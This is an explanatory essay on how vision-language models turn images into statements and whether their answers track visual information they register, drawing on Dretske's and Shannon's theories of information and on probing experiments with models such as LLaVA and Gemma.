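# Do vision-language models' reports of what they see track the visual information they register?

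## How a vision-language model turns an image into a statement

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about medical images. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept images as well as text. Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides the typical VLM into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that turns vectors into words, and a mechanism that connects the two.

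Suppose a user gives a vision-language model (VLM) a photograph of a red traffic light and asks, "What colour is the light?" If the model answers "The light is red", that answer may depend on the colour of the lamp in the photograph, or it may be what the model would have said about almost any photograph of a street. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how the model works. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) begins with such a case, in which the model answers "green".

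### From pixels to visual tokens

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each made up of three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The model resizes the photograph and cuts it into small squares called patches. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which gives 256 patches of 588 numbers each. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google that cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then pools them into 256 vectors, with sixteen patches to a vector. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists limits from 70 to 1,120 vectors per image for the newer Gemma 4 family.

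If the traffic light's red lamp is 40 pixels across in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, resizing the photograph to 224 pixels wide shrinks the lamp to about two pixels. The red may therefore be lost before the model computes anything.

If it survives, it enters the vision encoder. The encoder multiplies the numbers in each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, adds information about where the patch lay, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers (27 in the encoder that Brown and colleagues used). In each layer, every patch's vector can take in information from all the others. By the last layer, the vector for the lamp can carry the information that the reddish pixels belong to a round lamp, in a housing, on a pole. Most VLMs use an encoder already trained on some other task, often matching pictures to their captions.

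The language model can't process the encoder's vectors directly, so a projection converts each one into a vector of the same length as those the language model uses for words. *LatentLens* (2026) points out that a single linear transformation or a shallow network is enough for this, even when the language model itself stays unchanged. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. In a language model, a token is ordinarily a word or a piece of one. A visual token takes a place in the same sequence, but it stands for a patch of the image (or a pooled group of patches) and need not correspond to any word.

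### From visual tokens to a sentence

The language model now receives a single sequence of tokens. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order as the developer's standing instructions, then the visual tokens, then the question. The photograph may take up 256 tokens and the question about six.

Each place in the sequence has its own vector, and the model's layers revise it step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. After L layers the vector at a given place is therefore a plain sum,

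x_L = x_0 + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_L,

where x_0 is the vector that entered and each Δ is what one layer added. Elhage and colleagues note that information, once added, stays in the stream unless some later layer removes it. So an early layer can write "red" into the lamp's vector and the information can remain there to the top of the model, even if nothing ever reads it.

Attention is the operation that moves information between places. For a place i, an attention head (one of several such units in a layer) computes a weight A_ij for every place j that it may draw on. The weights add up to one, and they depend on how well a vector computed at i matches a vector computed at j. The head then forms the weighted sum

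r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where v_j is a further vector computed from the stream at j, and adds a transformed version of r_i to the stream at i. If the end of the question puts heavy weight on the lamp's tokens, information about the lamp's colour can flow there. "Attention" is only the name of this arithmetic. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, distinguish two routes for such information: straight from the visual tokens to the last place in the sequence, or first into the tokens of the question and from there to the last place.

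The last place is where the answer comes from. The model multiplies the final vector there by an output matrix, which yields one score for every token in its vocabulary, some 262,000 of them in Gemma 4. A function called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities:

p(w) = e^(s_w) / Σ_u e^(s_u).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If "red" scores two points above "green", it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability. The model selects a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again, producing "The light is red" one token at a time. When it reaches the colour word, the scores depend on the visual tokens, the question and the words "The light is". They also depend on what training on vast amounts of text has built into the layers, which alone makes "red" and "green" far more likely here than "purple".

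### Why the question usually cannot affect the visual tokens

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw on itself and earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that visual tokens therefore cannot benefit from the text that follows them. In most current VLMs the question comes after the image, so the tokens for a lamp are identical whether the user asks about the lamp, about a parked car or about nothing at all. Some models, including Gemma 3 and those of Brown and colleagues, loosen the mask within the image so that visual tokens can draw on one another in both directions, but these tokens still cannot draw on the question that follows.

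This makes it easier to measure what a model has registered, because if the lamp's tokens encode "red", that information did not come from the wording of the question.

If the question comes before the image, the model can encode the image with the question already in context. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested this order in five models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it shifted the visual tokens towards the concepts in the question, but accuracy fell from 35.1% to 27.0% on NaturalBench, a test that gives credit only when the model gets a whole group of related questions right. Four of the five models did worse with the question first, and the fifth did about equally well either way. Abhinandan and colleagues traced the loss to the position that produces the answer, which draws very little on the question when hundreds of visual tokens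 separate the two. Most developers recommend putting the image first.

Some VLMs use cross-attention instead of the common design. Their visual vectors never join the text sequence, and extra layers let the text draw on them. *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models, unlike models with the common design, do not update the visual vectors from layer to layer. The language model therefore has no series of changing visual states for a researcher to inspect.

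Models also differ in when vision enters training. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, use "late fusion" for adding vision to an existing language model and "early fusion" for training on images and text together from the start. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards early fusion, with Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini as examples. The encoder can also be trained jointly. Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one when both recipes had the same total computing budget. Joint training doesn't change the causal mask, so if the image comes before the question, the visual tokens still can't draw on the question.

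A few recent models have no separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 feeds patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model after little more than one matrix multiplication. Its standard layout puts text before the image, so the text could affect the visual tokens from the first layer. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, ran 797 photographs through the model with a fitting caption, with captions from other photographs and with no caption. The visual tokens hardly differed between these conditions until about layer 12 of 48. The early layers had in effect become an encoder that processed the picture largely independently of the text, even though nothing in the design forced them to.

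### What a wrong answer leaves open

If the model says of the red lamp, "The light is green," we can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. Veikherman and colleagues sort such errors into two groups: those where the model's internal states lack the evidence for the right answer, and those where the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it successfully. The second group is worth dividing further, which leaves three questions to ask about the red lamp.

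A model has registered information about an image if someone can recover that information from the model's internal states, whether or not the model uses it. The model may fail to register that the lamp is red because resizing shrank the lamp to a speck, glare washed out the colour, or the encoder kept the lamp's shape but lost its colour. A sharper image or a better encoder might then help, but improving the language model would not.

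A model uses registered information if that information makes a causal difference to its answer. Changing the information inside the model, while leaving everything else alone, would then change the answer or at least the probabilities behind it. A model can register information without using it. For example, the lamp's tokens can carry the information that the lamp is red through every layer without any later token position using it.

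A report is what the model states about the image, and the model can use information without reporting it. Suppose the red lamp's tokens raise the probability of "red" from 10% to 40%, while the user's wording ("It's gone green, hasn't it?") keeps "green" at 50%. The most probable answer is still "green", which is wrong.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. When a model correctly says that a traffic light is red, its answer may still come from a language prior, which is what the wording and general knowledge make likely without the image. A model that answered "red" to every question about a traffic light's color would score perfectly on photographs of red lights. It might even register the red each time without this affecting its answer.

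Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* describes an experiment that revealed such priors. Researchers altered pictures of familiar things so that a chessboard, for instance, no longer had eight rows, and asked five leading models of the time to count. The models mostly gave the usual number, and their accuracy on the altered pictures averaged about 17.5%. On ordinary chessboards, the same habit would have produced correct answers and looked like accurate perception.

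How often a model can answer correctly from its prior expectations, without using the image, depends on the question. When Salazar and colleagues withheld the image from Qwen3-VL-4B and asked where things were, with four possible answers, the model got between 22.7% and 26.4% right, about the same as guessing. Prior expectations help far more with questions about traffic lights and chessboards. A correct answer of "red" is grounded in the image, rather than lucky, if the model would have answered differently had the light been green. A report tracks registered information when it depends on that information and would have differed had the information differed.

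Researchers can't settle these questions from the model's sentence alone, whether it is right or wrong, so they look inside the model, mostly with three tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal states to test whether those states carry a given piece of information, such as the colour of the lamp. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it.

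The logit lens, also called vocabulary projection, passes a vector from a middle layer through the model's output layer to see which words score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and warned that it reveals only some of what a vector contains. *LatentLens*, a comparison across 15 VLMs, supports this for visual tokens. So if "red" is not among the top-scoring words, that is weak evidence that the vector lacks information about red.

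Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states when it answers. A researcher runs the model on a photograph of a green light, copies some of the internal states from that run into a run on a photograph of a red light, and checks whether the answer switches to "green".

In everyday speech, "the model sees the red light" can refer to any of these stages. It can mean that the photograph reached the encoder, that the model's internal states carry the information that the light is red, that this information influenced the answer, or only that the answer was "red". Someone who complains that a model "saw the red light and still said green" means that the model registered the red light, while someone who says a model "sees traffic lights very well" has probably only checked its answers. It is a separate question whether any of these states should be called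 perception, in the sense philosophers and psychologists debate, and that is easier to judge after examining the evidence about each stage.

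## What it is for a state or a statement to carry information about a scene

People who study vision-language models often say that some vector inside a model "carries the information" that a traffic light is red. The phrase needs explaining, because the vector isn't red and doesn't resemble a traffic light. The best-known account of what it means comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske wanted information to be something that exists whether or not anyone interprets it, so that it could help explain minds without presupposing them. His account is attractive here because a researcher can apply it to a network without first deciding whether the network understands anything.

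### Dretske's definition

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, puts the definition in one line. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing in question, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, the probability that there is petrol is 1. In the traffic-light case, r could be a particular pattern in the lamp's visual token. The token carries the information that the lamp is red if, given that pattern, the probability that the lamp is red is 1.

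The information a signal carries can depend on what the receiver already knows. Suppose the top lamp is lit in a black-and-white photograph. To someone who knows that the top lamp is always red, the photograph carries the information that the light is red, but to someone who doesn't, it carries only the information that the top lamp is lit. The second half of the definition excludes information the receiver already has. If the receiver knows that every light in a collection of photographs is red, no photograph in the collection can carry that information to them.

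Critics have called Dretske's use of k, the receiver's prior knowledge, circular because he goes on to define knowledge in terms of information. He replied that this prior knowledge rests on earlier signals, which can be traced back to signals that require no prior knowledge. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, remarks that nobody seems to have worked this out in detail. Applying k to a VLM raises a more practical difficulty, because k includes only knowledge, and much of what a model has absorbed from text is false or only usually true. A language prior that makes "red" the likely answer isn't part of k just because it is stored in the weights.

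If the probability has to be 1, information can't be false. Nothing can carry the information that the light is red unless the light is red. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. This sounds odd when applied to a model that says "The light is green" in front of a red light, because something false has plainly come out of it. What is false is the meaning of the sentence, and Dretske keeps meaning apart from information. If Herman says that he won't come to a party, the sentence means only that, though his saying it may also carry the information that he speaks English. In the same way, if some fault made a model swap the words "red" and "green" without fail, its sentence "The light is green" would carry the information that the light is red. (To explain how an inner state can itself be false, as a belief can, Dretske needed the further idea of what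 the state developed to do.)

Dretske also holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle. The sound in the hall carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. The path from a lamp through pixels, encoder, visual tokens and layers to a word is a longer chain of the same kind.

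The xerox principle is one of his reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. Suppose the standard were 90%, and each stage of a model passed on the colour correctly 95% of the time and otherwise flipped it. Every stage would meet the standard and so count as passing on the information, but a long enough chain of stages would not. The colour would be right 90.5% of the time after two stages, about 80% after five and about 67% after ten.

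He has two more reasons for requiring a probability of 100%. First, under a 90% standard, a signal could carry the information that a lamp is red and the information that it is round, but not that it is both, because the probability of both can fall below 90%. Second, under any standard below 100%, you could have the information that something is true without being able to know it. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from the bag's contents alone that the ball is red. Dretske asks why anyone should suppose that you have the information that it is.

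### Why a coincidence is not enough

A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature next door, even when both rooms are at 72°F. It would not have read 72 unless its own room had been at that temperature, but it could have read 72 with the other room at a different temperature. Dretske requires, in general, that a signal depend lawfully on the condition it carries information about. Someone who correctly predicts your future from tea leaves hasn't received information about it unless the leaves somehow depend on what you are going to do.

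This matters for networks because data sets often contain coincidences. Suppose that all the red lights in a set of photographs happen to come from a city with yellow lamp housings, and all the green ones from a city with black housings. A probe trained on a vector that responds only to the housing could then identify the lamp's colour with 100% accuracy on these photographs. But if someone recoloured a lamp without changing its housing, the vector would stay the same. On Dretske's account, the vector therefore carries information about the housing but not about the lamp's colour.

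No law of nature connects a pattern of numbers in Qwen or Gemma with red lamps. But Scarantino reports that by 1988 Dretske no longer required a law, only some condition, lawful or not, that explains why the correlation persists. A trained network can easily meet this weaker requirement, because its weights explain why the pattern recurs when the lamp is red, and its training explains why it has those weights.

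### Whether anything reaches a probability of 1

Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, thought that Dretske had moved from the real world to an idealised one. A textbook might give a Geiger counter's click as a signal that carries the information that a particle has arrived. Real counters miss some particles and give some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that they convey no information. Physicists have reported measurements with standard errors since the nineteenth century because some errors cannot be eliminated. On the xerox principle, Suppes points out that people expect information to decay as they pass it along, and that a theory of information should account for this.

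A voltmeter's spring could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere. Dretske replies that engineers don't count these possibilities when they work out how noisy the voltmeter is. They hold such things fixed and ask how well the pointer follows the voltage. Dretske calls these fixed conditions the channel conditions, and gives departures from them a probability of zero. Similarly, we ignore air molecules when we call a refrigerator empty. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, but thinks the same is true of our ordinary talk of knowing.

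In one way this reply suits a trained network better than a voltmeter, because the network's weights stay fixed once training ends, whereas a voltmeter's spring can weaken. The same photograph and question give the same internal states, apart from small rounding differences, and chance enters mainly when the model picks a word.

A network's errors usually come from the pictures rather than from a breakdown in the network. Low sun can make a traffic light's unlit red lens glow, or a shop sign can shine behind the pole. Scarantino makes this point about a doorbell. Perhaps we may ignore the possibility that a demon presses the button, but we can't ignore children who ring and run away, because children really do this. Their pranks bring the probability that a visitor is at the door, given that the bell rings, below 1. Low sun is just as ordinary in street photographs, so we can't ignore it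 either.

If we narrow the conditions to sharp photographs, taken at noon, with the lamp at least 20 pixels across, some vector may well determine the lamp's colour with certainty. But the claim would then cover only those photographs, and a researcher who kept excluding the pictures on which the vector failed could claim that almost any vector carries information about almost anything. Narrowing the conditions is defensible only if someone fixes them beforehand, for reasons unrelated to where the vector fails. I don't know of a natural way to choose such conditions for a system that accepts any image a user uploads.

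Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, identifies a further problem with requiring certainty. If a signal makes it certain that an animal is a zebra, it also makes certain whatever follows from that, including that the animal is not a cleverly painted mule. Dretske denied that looking could tell anyone such a thing. Easily made generated images raise the same problem for photographs. If a photograph makes it certain that a real street had a red light, it also makes it certain that no image generator produced the scene. Dretske could consistently reply that the photograph's being genuine is a channel condition, already certain before the model processes it, and so not information that the photograph carries. But then someone outside the model has to confirm that the photograph is genuine.

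So the definition works better as an ideal than as a test that real vectors must pass. Its requirement of dependence is worth keeping even if we drop the requirement that the probability be 1.

### Seeing a duck and seeing that it is a duck

You can see a duck without seeing that it is a duck, for example when it is far away in dim light. Dretske thinks psychologists and philosophers too often confuse seeing an object with seeing what it is. The object someone sees is the one they are getting information about, and what they see it to be depends on which piece of that information they have processed. Philosophers call seeing an object "non-epistemic seeing" because it requires no knowledge or belief about what the object is.

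Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, explains the difference by how a signal codes information. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what s's being F implies, and in analog form if it carries more. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it can't show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and the cup's shape and colour. This distinction differs from the usual one between continuous and discrete, so even a digital photograph is analog in Dretske's sense.

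Dretske models the step from one to the other as a speedometer connected to a set of tones. The car can go at any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, all equally likely, so the pointer carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits (a bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities). One tone sounds below 15 mph, a second from 15 to 24, a third from 25 to 49 and a fourth from 50 up. At 43 mph the third tone sounds, and it carries 2 bits, because it cuts 100 possibilities to 25. More than two-thirds of the information is lost, but the system now classifies speeds, treating 32 and 43 mph as the same. Dretske argues that nothing counts as recognising or classifying until information has been lost in this way, since a device that passed on everything it received would never treat two different inputs as alike.

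The loss also explains how someone can take in more than they come to believe. If you glance round a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view, you see all 28, but you don't believe that you saw 28, because you didn't count. Dretske says the number was in your experience but was never put into digital form. He cites George Sperling's 1960 experiments, in which people looked at nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four. Which ones they could name depended on a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone, so information about the other letters must have lasted at least that long.

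A VLM's visual tokens for a street scene may carry a light's colour along with its size, brightness and position, while the statement "The light is red" gives only the colour. If a model says there are "about 25" people in a photograph of 28, its tokens may still carry information about each person.

Dretske thinks seeing requires more than rich coding, however. A sensory state must also make its information available to something that can use it in cognition, and he says the speedometer with its tones neither sees nor knows the speed. Philosophers such as Tyler Burge and Ned Block draw the boundary of perception differently.

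### Measuring information in bits

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948, offers a measure that doesn't demand certainty. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a source S:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

A fair die has an entropy of about 2.6 bits. A traffic light that is equally likely to be red or green has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the source and a signal R is the amount by which the signal reduces that uncertainty on average:

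I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R).

Suppose that red and green are equally likely, and that an internal state of the model matches the colour 95% of the time, whichever colour it is. The uncertainty that remains once the state is known is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so the state carries about 0.71 bits about the colour. If the model's report matches the colour 75% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.81 bits, and the report carries about 0.19. Going from 95% to 75% looks like a modest drop in accuracy. In bits, nearly three-quarters of the information has disappeared between the state and the report.

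If 90% of the lights are red and the model says "red" every time, it is right 90% of the time, well above the 75% of the first model. Yet its report carries zero bits, because hearing it tells a listener nothing new about the light. If red and green are equally likely, a model that always names the wrong colour has an accuracy of zero, but each of its reports carries one full bit. A study that measures only accuracy or only information can therefore easily mislead.

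Dretske borrowed the underlying relations from Shannon but rejected the average as an account of content, because it measures how much information signals carry, not what that information is. As he puts it, there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. Likewise, "0.71 bits" would describe both a state that tracks the lamp's colour and one that tracks equally well whether the car below is moving. The figure also doesn't show what happened with this particular photograph, which a driver would want to know.

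The second gap has a repair. Scarantino uses a measure for single cases,

log₂ [P(s|r) / P(s)],

which compares the probability of a condition after the signal with its probability before. In the example, a report of "red" raises the probability that the light is red from 50% to 75%, which is worth about +0.58 bits. If the light is in fact green, the same report lowered the probability of the truth from 50% to 25%, which is worth −1 bit. Three-quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second gives 0.19 bits again, so the average was made up of mostly helpful reports and a few harmful ones. Dretske's own formula for single signals can't show this. Scarantino points out that it subtracts a quantity that is itself an average over the possible conditions. Here it would credit the report "red" with 0.19 bits about the light's being red and with the same 0.19 bits about its being green.

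Scarantino develops a graded successor to Dretske's account, on which a signal carries information about a condition if it changes that condition's probability relative to some background data. This allows Geiger counters and alarm calls to count as carrying information, but receiving information no longer guarantees knowledge, since the condition may turn out not to hold. That tradeoff seems acceptable for most VLM experiments.

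Researchers have begun to apply such measures to VLMs, often through partial information decomposition. This method separates the information that two sources carry about a third variable into what both carry, what each carries alone, and what is available only from the two together. In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied it to 26 open models on four multiple-choice tests, measuring the information that the image and the text carry about the model's own answer. The vision-only part was small throughout. The part available only from the image and text together was large on a general visual test and on one that asks whether an object is present, as one would expect if the question specifies what to look for and the image supplies the answer. Xiu and colleagues did not use the correct answers in the calculation,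 so their figures describe what the model's answer depends on, not whether it is true.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) report results that seem to contradict this. At the last layer of two older LLaVA models, language alone accounted for about 82% of the predictive information, vision alone for about 6%, and the combination for less than 2%. These figures don't necessarily mean that the models hardly use the picture, because Wu and colleagues recomputed the sources at every layer. By the last layer, the question's tokens have had many chances to draw on the visual tokens, and any information they took from the image counts as language. When Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question's tokens to the image, the vision-only part grew, which fits this reading. The two sets of figures differ largely because they measure different things, and interpreting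 either set requires knowing which vectors were used to calculate it.

### What processing can and cannot add

The data processing inequality says that no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about its source. If the report depends on the light only through an internal state, and the state depends on it only through the photograph, then

I(light; report) ≤ I(light; state) ≤ I(light; photograph).

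The figures of 0.19 and 0.71 bits obey this. Had the report carried 0.9 bits, it must have drawn on something besides that state.

A VLM often carries information about the same thing in more than one place. The lamp's token is one of hundreds, and others may also carry its colour, or evidence of it such as pedestrians crossing. The data-processing inequality therefore applies to everything the model has at a given stage, not to a single vector. *MIRL* (2026), which proposes a training method for VLMs, invokes the inequality by analogy for models that first describe an image and then reason about it, arguing that the answer can contain no more information about the image than the description preserved. That would be strictly true if the model had only its description to work from, but in the common design the visual tokens stay in the sequence, so later words can still draw on what the description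 left out.

Losses inside the model can be hard to identify for a different reason, which is that a processing step can rearrange information without losing it. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) examined the projection that turns the encoder's vectors into visual tokens, and found that it changed 40% to 60% of the rankings of which images lie nearest to which. That change alone doesn't show that information was lost. Stretching a map can also change which points are nearest to each other, but one can still recover the original. In a more direct test of loss, the study tried to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the projected ones, patch by patch. Poor reconstruction went with worse captions and helped explain wrong answers about fine detail. But a reconstruction could fail either because the information is gone or because the reconstructing network couldn't extract it.

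Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make that last distinction exact. An encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could turn the one into the other. For any real reader the encrypted text is nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

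I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The first term is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can achieve when guessing Y without X, and the second is the lowest that any can achieve with X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the true value of Y. The difference between the terms equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, but it can be far lower if V is small.

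Suppose that a state consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1. They have the same sign when the light is red and opposite signs when it is green, and the four possible pairs are equally common. The pair determines the colour, so the state contains a full bit of information about it. Suppose also that we read the state with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and converts it into a probability. Neither number alone is informative about the colour, and the probe can do no better than give red and green 50% each every time, so the information usable by this probe is zero. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers together, the product is +1 for red and −1 for green, and the same kind of probe can recover the full bit.

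The layer doesn't violate the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from the data creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes the converse risk that a representation contains a lot of information, but little of it is usable because the coding is highly nonlinear.

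Dretske made a similar point in 1981. A child who can't yet tell a daffodil from other flowers may have sharper eyes than her short-sighted teacher. She already gets enough information about the flower and only needs a new way of coding it. Similarly, the number 28 could be extracted from the view of the crowded room, but not at a glance. The speedometer's tones discard some information and make the rest easier to act on, and a good visual system has to do both.

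Whether a model has registered something therefore depends on what reads the information out, which could be a linear probe or the model's own later layers. If any reader counted, a model would register everything in its resized pixels before its first layer had computed anything. A probe may extract a colour that the later layers never could, or miss one that they use.

Language itself limits how much a model's report can convey about an image. In *An Transmission Theory for Vision-Language Models* (2025), Yao Fu treats the language model as a lossy channel for the bits of an image. He compares this to a witness describing a suspect to a police sketch artist, where no description, however long, can cover every detail of the face. Fu defines an image's "describable information" as the most that words could transmit about it, and holds that the channel's capacity depends on how expressive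 the language is, not on how capable the describer is. Real answers convey far less than this maximum, usually for good reason. A model that replies "red" to a question about a traffic light leaves out nearly everything in the photograph, but only the bits about the lamp's colour matter in judging the reply.

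## Measuring what a model has registered

To find out whether a model has registered the colour of a traffic light, researchers mostly try to recover the colour with probes or vocabulary projection. The details of both methods determine what a good or bad result means.

### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher has several thousand photographs of traffic lights, each with the label "red" or "green". She runs every photograph through the model, leaving the model's weights alone, and saves the vectors at one layer. The lamp may cover several patches, so she averages their vectors into a single vector h of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns h into a probability:

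p(red | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, to minimise the average of −log p(true label). With thousands of weights, a probe could memorise a small set of photographs, so researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, and they score the probe on photographs left out of training.

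The simplest score is accuracy. Another common one is ROC-AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen red light a higher score than a randomly chosen green one. If three red lights score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two green lights score 0.5 and 0.1, the red light scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does always answering "red", even when 90% of the lights are red. But ROC-AUC describes a whole collection of photographs. To say that the model registered the red in one particular photograph, the researcher has to choose a cutoff, and a probe with a high ROC-AUC can still be wrong fairly often at any cutoff.

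### How to read a visual token as words

Vocabulary projection uses the model's own output matrix to rank the vocabulary for a visual token's vector, so it needs no labels or training. Veikherman and colleagues apply it to LLaVA-1.6, an open model. For a plate in one photograph, the top words for the plate's tokens are uninformative in the early layers but include "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. For a hat and a bowl in other photographs, the right noun ranks first in the earliest layers.

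Projecting a model's image tokens onto its vocabulary can only reveal things the vocabulary has a word for. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) describes tests in which models had to find the same thing in two images. The models did much better with things that have names than with things that don't, although probes found enough information for the task in the models' states in both cases. Much of the gap closed once researchers taught the models arbitrary names for new shapes. Before the models learned those names, a researcher using the projection method would have had no word to look for.

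### Tasks that the encoder could solve and the model could not

Probes became central to this subject in 2024, when Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, in *Vision language models are blind*, gave four leading models seven tasks that a five-year-old could do. The models had to say, for example, whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, and which letter of a word had a red oval around it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest at 78%. All four could usually count five interlocking circles, but three of them almost never counted six correctly. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because the Olympic logo has five interlocking circles.

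The probes suggest that the errors arose after the images were encoded, although several models did almost perfectly once the shapes were further apart, as they would if their vision were blurred. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion parameters) and Phi-3.5 (4.2 billion), because outsiders can't inspect the internal states of GPT-4o or Claude. For the circles, they generated 11,100 images, trained a logistic regression on 8,880, used 1,110 to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 1,110. On both the circles and the crossing lines, the probes were at least 99.47% accurate on the encoders' vectors, and they were just as accurate after the projection into the language model. The full models got 73% and 84% on the circles, and 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing would give 33%.

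This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the model was given only a written question. Part of the gap may have arisen because the question left unclear how close counts as touching, although rewording the prompt and adding worked examples didn't help the leading models.

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, avoided most of this problem by using readouts that needed almost no training. They took four vision encoders and connected each to the same language model, leaving the encoders' weights unchanged. One task shows a dot on one picture and four lettered dots on another, and asks which of the four marks the same point. To answer from the encoder alone, they compared the vector at the first dot with the vectors at the four others and chose the most similar. Only the test of which object is closer needed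 a trained component. They also gave each full model a blank image with the same questions. The results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, were:

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
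| Which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Which picture matches in art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On most of these tasks, replacing the real image with a blank one left the full model's performance about the same or improved it, and changed its preferences among the answer letters very little. The same readouts kept working on the visual tokens through the projection and nearly all the language model's layers, so the information had not disappeared. Fu and colleagues then trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. On nearly every task, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projection.

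The comparison still somewhat favors the readout in the matching tasks. The researchers supply the positions of the five dots, so the readout starts from the vectors at those positions, while the full model must first find the dots and read their letters. After training, the language model put more attention on the dots, which suggests that finding them had been part of the difficulty. So these experiments show that the encoder's vectors make the matching easy when the dots' positions are given.

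Newer models do far better on some of these tests. Alibaba's model card for its Qwen3.5 models lists scores of about 97% on the 2024 test of circles and lines, against 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5 mini. The test is public and similar images are easy to generate, so some of the gain may come from training on such images. Counting has improved too. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash gives the exact number of dots at least 80% of the time even when there are about 150. On photographs with 8 to 80 objects, though, it gave the exact number only 52% of the time, and even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time when there were more than 60 objects.

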